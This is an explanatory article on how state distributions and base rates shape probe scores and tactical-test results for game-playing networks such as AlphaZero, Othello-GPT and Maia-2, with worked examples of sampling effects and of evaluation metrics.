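# Base rates and state distributions in probes and tactical tests of game-playing agents

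## Probes, tactical tests and the positions they use

Researchers commonly use probes and tactical tests to find out what a game-playing neural network has learned, beyond what its win rate shows. A probe is a simple classifier or regressor trained on the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers produce while it processes a position) to predict a concept, such as "the side to move is in check". A tactical test, which some papers call a behavioral test, is a set of chosen positions in which the agent passes by playing, or avoiding, specified moves. A probe's accuracy and a test's pass rate both depend on the positions used.

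Probes and tactical tests often use positions that differ from the ones the agent meets when it plays. A chess probe may use positions from human games although the network learned only from its own games, and a test in the board game Hex may use boards that a program assembled piece by piece. How well the results apply to real play depends largely on the state distribution and the base rate. The state distribution is how often each position occurs under a stated way of producing positions. The base rate is the share of those positions in which a concept is present.

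### The agent

The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with a search procedure and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go in 2017. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as (**p**, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the board position and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The policy **p** gives a probability for each move. The value estimate v is a single number for the expected result of the game, with a win at +1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1.

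Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates continuations from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the policy rates as likely and that have led to good values so far. AlphaZero then chooses its move according to how often the simulations visited each candidate. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy controls the breadth of the search tree and the value estimate controls its depth.

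The network trains by self-play, starting with random parameters and using the search to play both sides of every game. Gradient descent then minimises the loss (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖², which pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result z and the policy **p** towards the search's move probabilities **π**; the last term keeps the parameters small. The updated network plays the next games, so all its training positions come from games played by earlier versions of itself.

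Two of these terms are ambiguous. "The agent" can mean the network alone or the network with its search. A probe examines only the network, but a tactical test can run on either. In reinforcement learning generally, "policy" means any rule that maps states to actions, so in that wider sense it includes the search.

### One probe from start to finish

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, took every position in them and removed duplicates. An opening position that occurred in thousands of games counted only once, so the probe set did not preserve even the frequencies of human play.

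Next they used rules to label the positions. They defined a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. One of the simplest returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these functions and took others, such as those for mobility and king safety, from the evaluation code of the chess engine Stockfish 8.

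They then fed each position to the network and recorded the activations at each of 20 layers. One layer produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, which form a vector **z**. For a yes-or-no concept the probe computes

σ(**w** · **z** + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the weights **w** and the constant b that bring this output closest to the labels, in mean squared error, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. For a concept with a numerical value the probe is the same without σ.

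The last step is to score the probe on positions that were not used to fit it. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues reported 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a constant answer scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. This scale works because they had balanced the data to contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Some concepts are so rare that balancing left only 50,363 positions to train on. In one of their controls, they fitted the same probe to the raw board input.

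The researchers repeated the procedure for every layer and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They used human games because these gave a fixed set of positions, so any change in score between checkpoints had to come from the network. Positions from self-play would have changed as the network trained.

A high score shows that a simple formula can recover the concept from the activations, but not that the network uses the concept to choose moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the probe as an auxiliary model that is trained after the agent and has no effect on the agent's behaviour. McGrath and colleagues also say that they cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder, which is another feature that accompanies it. Testing on held-out positions only partly helps, because they come from the same pool as the training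 positions, and a feature that accompanies the concept throughout the pool will accompany it in both sets.

The probe's simplicity also matters. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from move sequences alone. In 2023, Li and colleagues recovered the full board from its activations using nonlinear probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the resulting worry that the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the board. Nanda and colleagues answered this worry, also in 2023, by showing that linear probes can recover the board too if the labels mark each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

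### One tactical test

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) paired probes with tactical tests in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* because a network may encode a concept without using it. Their agent was an AlphaZero-style player of Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move or leave the board, and no game ends in a draw.

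A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour are separated by two empty cells, A and B, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes A, the owner can keep the connection by playing B. To test bridges, Lovering and colleagues put the pattern at a random place on an empty board and joined it to the edges its owner needs. They also gave the opponent a chain up to the same spot, so that whoever fails there loses. They then added the fewest random pieces needed to make the board valid. White plays A, and the agent passes if it replies at B and goes on to win. They built 100 such boards for each concept.

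In the test for "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, the agent passes if it leaves them empty while the game continues. Lovering and colleagues treat passing a test as necessary but not sufficient for having the concept, and they acknowledge a confounder. Every board that requires the agent to complete a connection could also be a case of "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain", so an agent that only interrupts such chains might pass on all of those boards.

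### State distributions and base rates

In its lecture slides on reinforcement learning, McGill University (2026) defines d(s) as the fraction of time steps that an agent spends in state s, and uses it to weight an average error. Probe scores and pass rates have the same form. Let r(s) be 1 if the probe or the agent is right in position s, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

score = Σ d(s) r(s),

where the sum runs over all positions and d is whatever distribution the researcher sampled from. Put the concept's label c(s) in place of r(s), and the same sum gives the base rate.

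To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a probe predicts whether the side to move is in check, and is right in 70% of the positions with a check and 95% of the others. One researcher scores it on 1,000 positions from the agent's games, and another on 1,000 positions from a puzzle collection, where checks are common.

| | Agent's games | Puzzle collection |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with a check | 40 | 300 |
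| Base rate | 4% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 94.0% | 87.5% |

Both columns use the same network and the same probe, and both figures are correct. A score is an average over the positions someone chose, so it is evidence only about those positions. Applying it to a match, a tournament or chess in general requires a further argument that the positions there are similar in the respects that matter.

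Most readers of such a score have in mind the play distribution, which the agent produces in actual use, against its real opponents and with its real search settings. Even self-play games can differ from this distribution. McGrath and colleagues generated training games with 800 simulations per move and picked the early moves partly at random, for variety. In the 2017 match against Stockfish, Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a minute per move, enough to search nearly five million positions at its speed of about 80,000 a second. A much deeper search and a different opponent will lead to different games.

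In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to a 270-million-parameter chess transformer on standard positions, then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. For knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), accuracy fell from 83.60% to 72.36%. Across six concepts and three types of probe, the drop ranged from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. That may be true, but the results would fit equally well if the network still encoded the concepts on Chess960 boards and the probes fitted to standard boards no longer matched that encoding. Probes trained only on Chess960 scored higher on Chess960 than the standard-chess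 probes in nine of the 18 combinations of concept and probe type, and lower in the other nine. With only 40 positions per concept, this does not settle which explanation is right.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines terms for positions inside and outside an agent's experience. Let π be the agent's policy in the broad sense, and α a small positive probability.

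- On-policy states are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows π from a permitted starting state.
- Off-policy states are those that some policy would reach with probability greater than α, but π does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy reaches with probability greater than α.

They illustrate this with a gridworld, a small maze of squares. The agent always starts on the same square, can move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. The squares along its learned route are on-policy, and those along routes it could take but does not are off-policy. Because every move goes to the right, the agent can never reach the upper left corner, the lower left corner, or a pocket behind a wall. These squares are called unreachable, although an agent placed in the upper left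 corner could still walk to the goal.

The definitions need care in board games. Witty and colleagues worked with a single-player setting, but in chess or Hex the opponent's moves are part of the environment, so an agent has a different set of on-policy states against each opponent. Almost any particular middlegame position in chess has a probability near zero, so a fixed threshold α would leave little except openings in the on-policy set. In practice the partition is more useful for kinds of position, such as rook endgames with a check available, than for single positions. It also ignores frequency above the threshold, so a kind of position that occurs in every game and one that occurs in every thousandth game can both be on-policy.

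### Wrong frequencies, missing kinds and impossible positions

A set of test positions can misrepresent play in three ways that call for different remedies. These build on a distinction that Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) draw in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* between a change in how probable things are and a change in the support, the set of things with nonzero probability.

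The mildest problem is a test set that has the right kinds of positions in the wrong proportions. The puzzle collection above is an example, since it contains positions with and without checks, as the agent's games do. If the researcher gives check positions less weight and other positions more, so that checks make up 4% of the total weight, the accuracy is 94.0% again. This correction assumes that checks in the puzzles are as easy for the probe as checks in the games, which is not a safe assumption.

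Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of positions that are missing from a collection. If a collection has no positions with a check, there are none to give more weight. Fang and colleagues prove the general form of this for classifiers whose loss is always positive. The weighted average of the loss equals the true average when the sample covers the whole target distribution, but it is too low for every classifier when part of the target is missing, because the loss on that part is left out. The only way to fix this is to collect the missing positions.

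Impossible positions are boards that no sequence of legal moves from the start can produce. They are easy to make by accident in chess. In *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp reports that he and Peter Österlund checked a random sample of one million candidate positions and found 56,011 legal, under 6%. They are easier to avoid in Hex, because pieces stay where they are, so any board with the right number of pieces on each side and no finished chain could have come from a legal game. Impossible positions don't distort an average over play if the researcher can recognise them and give them a weight of zero. If they are left in, they shift the score even though they never occur in play, and in a probe's training set they also alter the fitted weights.

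Impossible positions differ from off-policy ones, which the agent doesn't normally meet but a new opponent could steer it into. No opponent can produce an impossible position. An unreachable state in a test set isn't always a mistake, since Witty and colleagues deliberately built such states in the Atari game Amidar to see whether an agent could cope with them.

One set of positions can have all of these defects, and statistics alone will not separate them. The usual two-sample tests check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Fang and colleagues point out that these tests give a positive result whenever the distributions differ, whether or not their supports differ. To find out whether a kind of position is scarce or absent, a researcher has to define that kind and count it in both sets.

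## Why self-play and game records contain some positions far more often than others

How often a position appears in a pool depends partly on the game and partly on the people who build the pool. They decide who plays, when a game stops, how many positions each game contributes and whether a repeated position counts once or every time. Each decision changes the base rates of concepts, though it is often made for other reasons.

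### From games to positions

Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of 30-move and 120-move chess games. A researcher who draws positions at random takes 80% of them from the long games, because 120 / (30 + 120) = 0.8. A researcher who first draws a game at random, and then a position from it, takes 50% from the long games. If passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) appear in 10% of the positions in short games and 40% of those in long ones, the first researcher finds a base rate of 34% and the second finds 25%.

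Both figures are valid. Sampling by position gives the fraction of time steps at which the agent must choose a move with a passed pawn on the board. Sampling by game gives each game equal weight, however long it lasts. If a researcher samples a test set one way and compares it with play counted the other way, the frequencies will differ even if the games are identical.

Neighbouring positions in a game are also very similar. A chess move changes only a few squares, so a passed pawn that survives for 40 plies (a ply is one move by one player) yields 40 nearly identical examples. All positions from a game also share its result, so a network can reduce its training error by memorising games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. When AlphaGo's value network was trained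 on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. When it was trained on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, the gap almost closed, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234. The second set also had many more games and came from a different source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking one position per game.

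For AlphaZero's training, McGrath and colleagues used a milder rule, sampling at most 30 positions per game on average, and they also give correlation between successive positions as the reason. The cap also cancels most of the length weighting. A 30-move game has about 60 positions and a 120-move game about 240, but if each contributes 30, they count equally in the sample. A late endgame that only long games reach is therefore rarer in the training data than in the full games.

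In *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) changed how much games of different lengths contribute to training by weighting each position according to its game's duration. They separately tested two other changes to the mix of positions. Across fourteen board games, they found large improvements early in training for some games and small improvements on average. The best weighting for training apparently depends on the game, and it may not be the right one for measuring what the agent knows.

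Deduplication removes many opening positions but almost no middlegame positions, which hardly ever recur. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 games with 80 positions each, the first ten positions of all the games might include only 20,000 distinct positions, while all later positions are distinct. The early positions would then make up 12.5% of the collection before deduplication and about 0.3% afterwards. If a concept is present in all of the early positions and 5% of the later ones, as might roughly be true of "both players can still castle", deduplication alone lowers its base rate from 16.9% to 5.3%.

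The number of repeats also depends on how positions are compared. McGrath and colleagues compared positions by their Forsyth-Edwards Notation, a line of text that records the placement of the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters. If the comparison includes the move counters, the same board reached at move 12 and at move 14 counts as two positions. AlphaZero's network normally reads the last eight board positions, so two games that reach the same board by different routes give it different inputs and possibly different activations, but deduplicating by board keeps only one of them.

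### What AlphaZero's settings make rare

A self-play program's settings determine which positions occur in its games. McGrath and colleagues describe their settings in enough detail to trace these effects.

During the first thirty plies, AlphaZero picks its move at random, with higher probabilities for moves that the search visited more often. If the most visited move has a 75% chance of being played at each of these plies, a game has a 0.75³⁰ chance, about 1 in 5,600, of following it every time, so almost every game deviates somewhere in the opening. After ply 30, AlphaZero always plays the most visited move, which removes this source of variety. Positions in which one side has just blundered a queen at move 40 are very rare once the network is strong, because neither player will choose the blunder, and so the replies that punish it are rare too.

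The second source of variety is noise. AlphaZero's search starts from the policy's probabilities for the legal moves, called priors, and McGrath and colleagues add Dirichlet(0.3) noise to 25% of them. Dirichlet noise is a list of random numbers that sum to 1, with much of the total usually on a few moves. In the usual formula, the new prior is 0.75 times the old one plus 0.25 times the noise. A move with a prior of 0.1% that draws 20% of the noise rises to 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 5%.

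A 5% prior is enough to make the search try the move. If the move turns out well, it gathers visits and AlphaZero may play it, which adds positions to the training data that the policy would have missed. If the move loses a piece, the search usually detects this within its 800 simulations and spends the rest on other moves. The noise therefore adds overlooked good moves to the games much more readily than bad ones, so positions after a bad move stay scarce.

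Resignation has the largest effect on endgames. In 80% of AlphaZero's self-play games, a player resigns once its expected score is 5% or less, which corresponds to a value estimate of −0.9 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1. AlphaZero plays out the other 20%. Suppose 100 games would each produce a winner and last 100 plies if played out, with the loser's expected score falling to 5% at ply 80 and staying there. About 80 of those games would end around ply 80, so only about 20 would contribute positions from the last 20 plies.

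| How the positions are collected | Share from the last 20 plies |
|---|---|
| Every game played out, all positions used | 20% |
| 80 games resigned at ply 80, all positions used | 4.8% |
| 80 games resigned at ply 80, 30 positions spread evenly over each game | 4.0% |

In the second row, the 20 complete games contribute 400 such positions to a total of 8,400. The cap lowers the share slightly further because it allows no more positions from a complete game than from a resigned one. Real self-play also contains draws, most of which have no such phase, so the share in an actual pool would be even smaller.

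The missing positions are endgames that are lost for one side and won for the other. Mating with a king and rook against a bare king is elementary for a human player, but self-play reaches it only in that fifth of the games. Concepts such as "the side to move can give mate in one" also become rarer. An opponent who refuses to resign will bring the agent into these positions in every game the agent wins, so they can be much more common in use than in training.

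The threshold also depends on the network's evaluation of the position. If the network evaluates a defensible position as lost, it resigns, and the game stops before the defence can succeed. Only the one game in five that AlphaZero plays out can correct the error. The kinds of position that the network systematically undervalues are therefore underrepresented in its training games, which is a problem for anyone searching those games for the agent's weak spots.

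Two further settings matter less. A cap of 512 plies cuts off very long games, which removes late positions where the players manoeuvre without making progress. Training also samples batches of 4,096 from only the latest million positions, so AlphaZero draws as many positions as this buffer holds every 244 steps. By the end of training, the buffer contains the play of recent, strong networks, and a researcher who samples from it will not find the positions that followed the crude mistakes of early networks.

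### Human games and engine matches

Human records have a similar gap at the end of games because strong players often resign lost positions and agree to draws in level ones, and no rule requires a fifth of the games to continue to checkmate. Positions from fashionable openings also appear more often because thousands of players copy them.

The choice of opponents can shift a pool of positions more than any of these factors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes chess models trained on several collections of games, including one of 8 million games in which the engine Stockfish always plays White against engines of varying strength. Stockfish is superhuman, so White must rarely be losing in these games, while Black often is. The base rate of "the side to move is losing" would then be much higher when Black is to move, and a probe for this concept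 could do well partly by detecting whose turn it is.

The same work also uses random games, none of which end by resignation or an agreed draw, so they include the final positions that human players skip. However, all the training sets leave out games of more than 150 moves, which removes some of these positions. Random chess games tend to be long, and the longest are the most likely to reach a nearly empty board.

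### Adding positions that play would miss

Some developers correct for missing positions by starting games from positions that ordinary play does not reach. AlphaGo's developers used a similar method to train its value network. In each of 30 million games, they used one policy up to a randomly chosen turn, made one random legal move, and then used a stronger policy to the end. They kept the position right after the random move, so the value network learned from positions slightly different from those that good play produces.

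KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu began, seeds its training by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions supplied from outside. These include difficult opening sequences that KataGo had played badly or seldom reached in self-play. After researchers built an adversary in 2022 that beat KataGo by exploiting its misjudgement of large circular groups of stones, the project added positions of that kind as well. Seeding makes it easy to train on a rare kind of position, but someone first has to know that the kind exists. It also deliberately makes the training distribution differ from the play distribution, so a position can be fairly common in KataGo's training data and almost absent from its normal games.

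Yamana's *Egaroucid Free Training Data* offers more systematic control over starting positions in Othello. Its games begin with a fixed number of random moves, after which two Othello engines, Egaroucid and Edax, play on. The number of random moves ranges from 8 to 59, with one million games for each setting. Since an Othello game has at most 60 moves, the games at the upper end are almost entirely random. Because the number of random moves is recorded, researchers know where competent play begins in each game and can choose how many games to take from each setting. Pooling all the settings would produce a distribution of positions that doesn't match any player's.

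### Othello-GPT's championship and random games

The contrast between skilled and random play is clearest in the training sets of Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of the model on championship games and another on synthetic ones. They combined championship games from two online archives, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921, and split them 8:2 into training and validation sets. To measure how well each model had learned the rules, they checked whether the move it rated most likely was legal at each step of the validation games.

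| | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the moves | Expert human players | A program, at random among legal moves |
| Training games | About 112,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Validation games | About 28,000 | 3,796,010 |
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |

An untrained model had an error rate of 93.29%, so both versions had learned a great deal. Their error rates alone don't show whether random games teach the rules better than expert games do, because the synthetic set is almost 180 times larger. The two rates also presumably come from different positions, since each set has its own validation games.

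Commenters on *large language models learn to represent the world*, a LessWrong post, discussed other explanations. One was that the network is too small to learn both the legal moves and good strategy. Another was that expert games leave the rules underdetermined, because many legal moves never occur in them. For example, no number of expert games could rule out a version of Othello whose rules differ only in a position that experts avoid.

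The argument about missing moves is logically sound, but it doesn't explain the 5.17% error rate well. A model that learned slightly wrong rules, compatible with all expert play, would still predict legal moves in most held-out expert games and make its errors in positions that experts avoid. The smaller amount of data seems a simpler explanation for the errors on championship positions, although a fair test would train on equal numbers of both kinds of game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* has two suitable chess datasets, one with about 500,000 high-quality games and the other with 500,000 random games.

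*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) comes closer to the test that the commenters' argument requires. It measures how often models trained on real Othello and chess games produce legal moves after random sequences of legal moves. It also counts how many runs of n consecutive moves from the random sequences and from held-out real games occur in the training games, and the two sets differ clearly. The legal-move rate in such a test is measured on off-policy positions, and can be well below the rate in games between competent players.

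Li and colleagues also trained a model on Othello games with a quarter of the game tree missing. Othello has four possible first moves, and they removed every game that starts with one of them, C5. The model still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which shows that a gap in the training data doesn't always harm performance. They note that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the model had probably seen some of the boards from the missing quarter in games with other openings. The four first moves are also equivalent under the symmetries of the board, so every position after C5 has a rotated or reflected counterpart after another opening. Removing C5 therefore removes many sequences but hardly any kinds of position, although the model has no built-in knowledge of the board's geometry and would have to learn how these counterparts are related.

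### Random moves do not sample the game tree evenly

"Random games" can mean two things, and the Othello-GPT paper describes both. Li and colleagues write that the synthetic games consist of "legal but otherwise random moves" and that they produced the games by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree". Each leaf is the end of one complete game. The two procedures give different distributions whenever some moves leave more possible continuations than others.

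If a program picks uniformly among the legal moves at each turn, the probability of a complete game is the product of 1 / (number of legal moves) over all its turns. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses this formula for its own random Othello games. For example, in a game that ends after two moves, the first player might choose between A, which allows one reply, and B, which allows three. The one game that starts with A then has probability 1/2, and each of the three that start with B has probability 1/6.

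| Complete game | Uniform choice of moves | Uniform choice of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A, then its only reply | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B, then the first reply | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, then the second reply | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, then the third reply | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/4 |

The position after A occurs in half of the games under the first procedure and in a quarter under the second. In general, random moves produce lines in which the players have few choices more often than an even sample of the leaves does. The difference can be enormous in Othello, where a game can end after as few as nine moves if one player loses every disc. Random moves occasionally reach such an ending because its probability is a product of only nine fractions. But nearly all leaves of the tree lie much deeper, so an even sample of 20 million leaves would almost certainly contain none of these early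 endings.

Li and colleagues almost certainly used random moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the synthetic model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and state that its valid moves "are uniformly chosen". Wattenberg also co-wrote the original paper. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda also describes games in which a program chose each legal move uniformly at random, and he thanks Kenneth Li for comments on the post. Sampling leaves evenly would also have been impractical, because a program would have to choose each move in proportion to the number of complete games that follow it, and nobody can count those for the early positions of Othello.

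The model's best prediction depends on which sampling method was used. With random moves, it gives every legal move the same probability. With evenly sampled leaves, it favours moves that open up more continuations, so in the small tree it gives B a probability of 3/4. A researcher who compares the model's predictions with the wrong target will count correct predictions as errors.

Uniform random moves can also produce almost no examples of some legal positions. Chawla and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of standard Othello and DelFlank, a variant with a different starting layout in which a player removes the enclosed discs instead of flipping them and may play next to any disc of their own. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, they expect about 19,500 to still be legal in standard Othello at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. Sequences legal in both games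 can continue to move 50 or beyond, but the number of possible DelFlank games grows so quickly with each move that random play almost never follows them.

This scarcity affects how well probes can recover the board from the network. On these shared sequences, a layer 5 probe for the DelFlank board is about 67% accurate, although DelFlank probes are highly accurate on ordinary random DelFlank games. A probe for the standard board is about 99% accurate on the same sequences. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model settles on standard Othello and its representation of the DelFlank board degrades. Settling on standard Othello is reasonable because, in the training data, a long sequence that is legal in both games nearly always came from standard Othello. A researcher who drew test positions only from random DelFlank games would be very unlikely to see the failure, even in a sample of millions.

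## What the base rate does to a probe's score

Suppose a probe predicts whether the side to move can give mate in one. It is right in 95% of the positions where a mate exists and in 95% of those where none does, so its accuracy is 95% on a balanced test set, which has equal numbers of both. If a mate in one exists in only 1% of the positions in the agent's games, 10,000 of those positions give these counts:

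| | Mate in one | No mate in one |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers "yes" | 95 | 495 |
| Probe answers "no" | 5 | 9,405 |

The probe outputs "yes" 590 times, and only 95 of those outputs, or 16%, are correct. Its accuracy is still 95%, but a rule that always outputs "no" is 99% accurate without using the board.

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the base rate b, the true positive rate t (the share of positions with the concept in which the probe answers "yes") and the false positive rate f (the share of positions without the concept in which it also answers "yes"):

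precision = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b)).

In the example, the share of alarms that are true is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%. The relation is simpler in odds, where the odds that an alarm is true are t/f times b/(1 − b). In the example t/f is 19 and the odds of a mate before the probe is run are 1 to 99, so the odds after an alarm are 19 to 99. For half of the alarms to be true, t/f would have to be 99, so a probe that still detects 95% of the mates would need a false positive rate just under 1% instead of 5%.

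### Which measures depend on the base rate

In the table below, the probe is fixed at t = 95% and f = 5%, and only the base rate changes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels, here "yes" and "no", so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Base rate | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
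| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Precision | 95% | 68% | 16% |
| F1 | 95% | 79% | 28% |
| Macro F1 | 95% | 88% | 62% |
| Macro F1 of always answering "no" | 33% | 47% | 50% |

Accuracy equals t·b + (1 − f)·(1 − b). It stays constant here only because the probe is equally accurate on both kinds of position. The invented check probe described earlier was less accurate on positions with a check, so its accuracy fell as checks became more common.

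The true and false positive rates don't depend on b, because each is a share within one group of positions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on b either, because it compares one position from each group. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a random position with the concept than to a random position without it.

A measure that ignores the base rate can make a probe look more useful than it is. A probe that flags 95% of positives and 5% of negatives has an AUROC of about 0.99 if its outputs in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. At a base rate of 1%, the same probe gives about five false alarms for every correct detection.

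These measures can still change if the mix of positions within a class changes. Suppose the mate-in-one probe has a false positive rate of 1% when the enemy king is safe and 9% when it is exposed. If half of the positions without a mate have an exposed king, f is 5%. In a puzzle collection where 90% of the positions without a mate have an exposed king, f rises to 8.2%, and AUROC would probably fall too. Reporting AUROC therefore removes the effect of the base rate but not of how hard the examples are.

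For concepts with a numerical value, McGrath and colleagues used the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the concept from its mean).

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean has an r² of 0. Because r² compares the probe's squared error with the variance of the concept across the positions, it changes with that variance even if the probe's errors stay the same. For example, suppose a probe for the material balance has a mean squared error of 1 pawn squared. In a collection of amateur games with a variance of 9, r² is 0.89. In games between strong engines, where one side is seldom far ahead in material, the variance might be 2, and r² would be 0.50. The probe's typical error is one pawn in both collections, but a researcher who saw only r² might conclude that the network represents material poorly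 in engine games.

### Why twice the accuracy minus one needs balanced data

McGrath and colleagues' score for yes-or-no concepts measures a probe's gain in accuracy over random labels. On a balanced set, a rule that ignores the position is right half the time, however often it answers "yes". A probe with accuracy a gains a − ½ over that rule, and the largest possible gain is ½. The score is the probe's gain divided by the largest possible gain, which is 2a − 1.

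Balancing also removes the base rate from the score. With equal numbers of both kinds of position, a = (t + 1 − f)/2, so 2a − 1 = t − f, which depends only on the two rates. This lets researchers put a concept that occurs in one position in a thousand on the same scale as one that occurs in one in three.

Neither property holds on unbalanced data. If 1% of the positions contain a mate in one, always answering "no" scores 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98, while the probe from the example scores 0.90. Random labels are still right half of the time, but a rule that ignores the board can now do better. Measured against the constant answer instead, the probe scores (0.95 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = −4, because it makes five times as many errors.

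The balanced score also doesn't show how a probe's errors divide between misses and false alarms. A probe with t = 99% and f = 9% and another with t = 91% and f = 1% both score 0.90. At a base rate of 1%, 10% of the first probe's alarms are true, against 48% of the second's. The false positive rate matters much more than the true positive rate when a concept is rare, so a balanced score is far more informative if the researcher reports t and f with it.

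### Rare labels in Maia-2 and Sokoban

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) balanced the training data but not the test data for their probes of Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human chess player of a given strength will make. They drew 500,000 positions at random from games played on the website Lichess in December 2023. For yes-or-no concepts, such as "the side to move can capture the enemy queen", they discarded examples of the more common label until both labels were equally frequent (downsampling), then fitted logistic probes. They scored these probes by macro F1 on an unbalanced test set, and scored probes for numerical concepts by r².

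This design gives the probe enough examples of a rare concept during training and still tests it at the frequencies of human play. Those frequencies suit Maia-2 because it is meant to predict human moves. However, a probe trained on balanced data tends to produce too many false positives at a low base rate unless the researcher adjusts its threshold, and macro F1 penalises them heavily. The score of the probe in the table above drops from 95% to 62% with no change in the network. Scores for Maia-2 are therefore not comparable with McGrath and colleagues' scores for AlphaZero, and scores for two Maia-2 concepts with different base rates are not strictly comparable with each other.

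Tang and colleagues mainly compared each concept's scores across the skill levels supplied to Maia-2. Stockfish's overall evaluation became easier to recover from the later layers as the skill level rose, while "owns two bishops" did not. The base rate can't explain that difference, because the positions, and therefore the base rates, were the same at every skill level.

Probes for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, have more labels and an even less balanced distribution. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays the game on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both used the labels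 up, down, left, right and "never".

Most squares are labelled "never", because the agent crosses only part of the board and pushes boxes over even less of it, so Bush and colleagues reported macro F1 instead of accuracy. If 90% of the labels were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. Its F1 would be 95% for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, giving a macro F1 of 19%.

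The base rates in this experiment come from the agent's own play. Bush and colleagues ran the agent for 3,000 episodes to train the probes and for 1,000 episodes on separate levels to test them. They had to, because each label describes what the agent does later in the same episode. The base rates therefore also change during an episode. Near the end, the agent has few moves left and almost every square is labeled "never", so a sample with more late positions would have different base rates even with the same agent and levels.

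Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw observation, and the probes on the agent's activations did far better. Each probe received either one square or a 3 × 3 patch. The larger patch improved the baseline considerably but hardly improved the probes on activations, which suggests that the agent stores information about a square at that square's place in the network. The baseline is fairly weak because it uses at most nine squares, while the activations at one square can combine information from much of the board. A large advantage over it shows that the agent gathers distant information, but simpler whole-board features, such as the direction of the nearest free target, might produce part of the advantage. Bush and colleagues' stronger evidence for planning is that editing these representations changed the agent's behaviour accordingly.

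### What simple rules score on the Othello board

Several researchers have probed the same published Othello-GPT model, which allows a longer series of comparisons. The probes label each of the 64 squares after each move. Li and colleagues used absolute colours, and Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" and "yours" labels. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) repeated both kinds of probe and compared them with simple rules. The table gives the best layer in each case.

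| Accuracy of probes on the trained network | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
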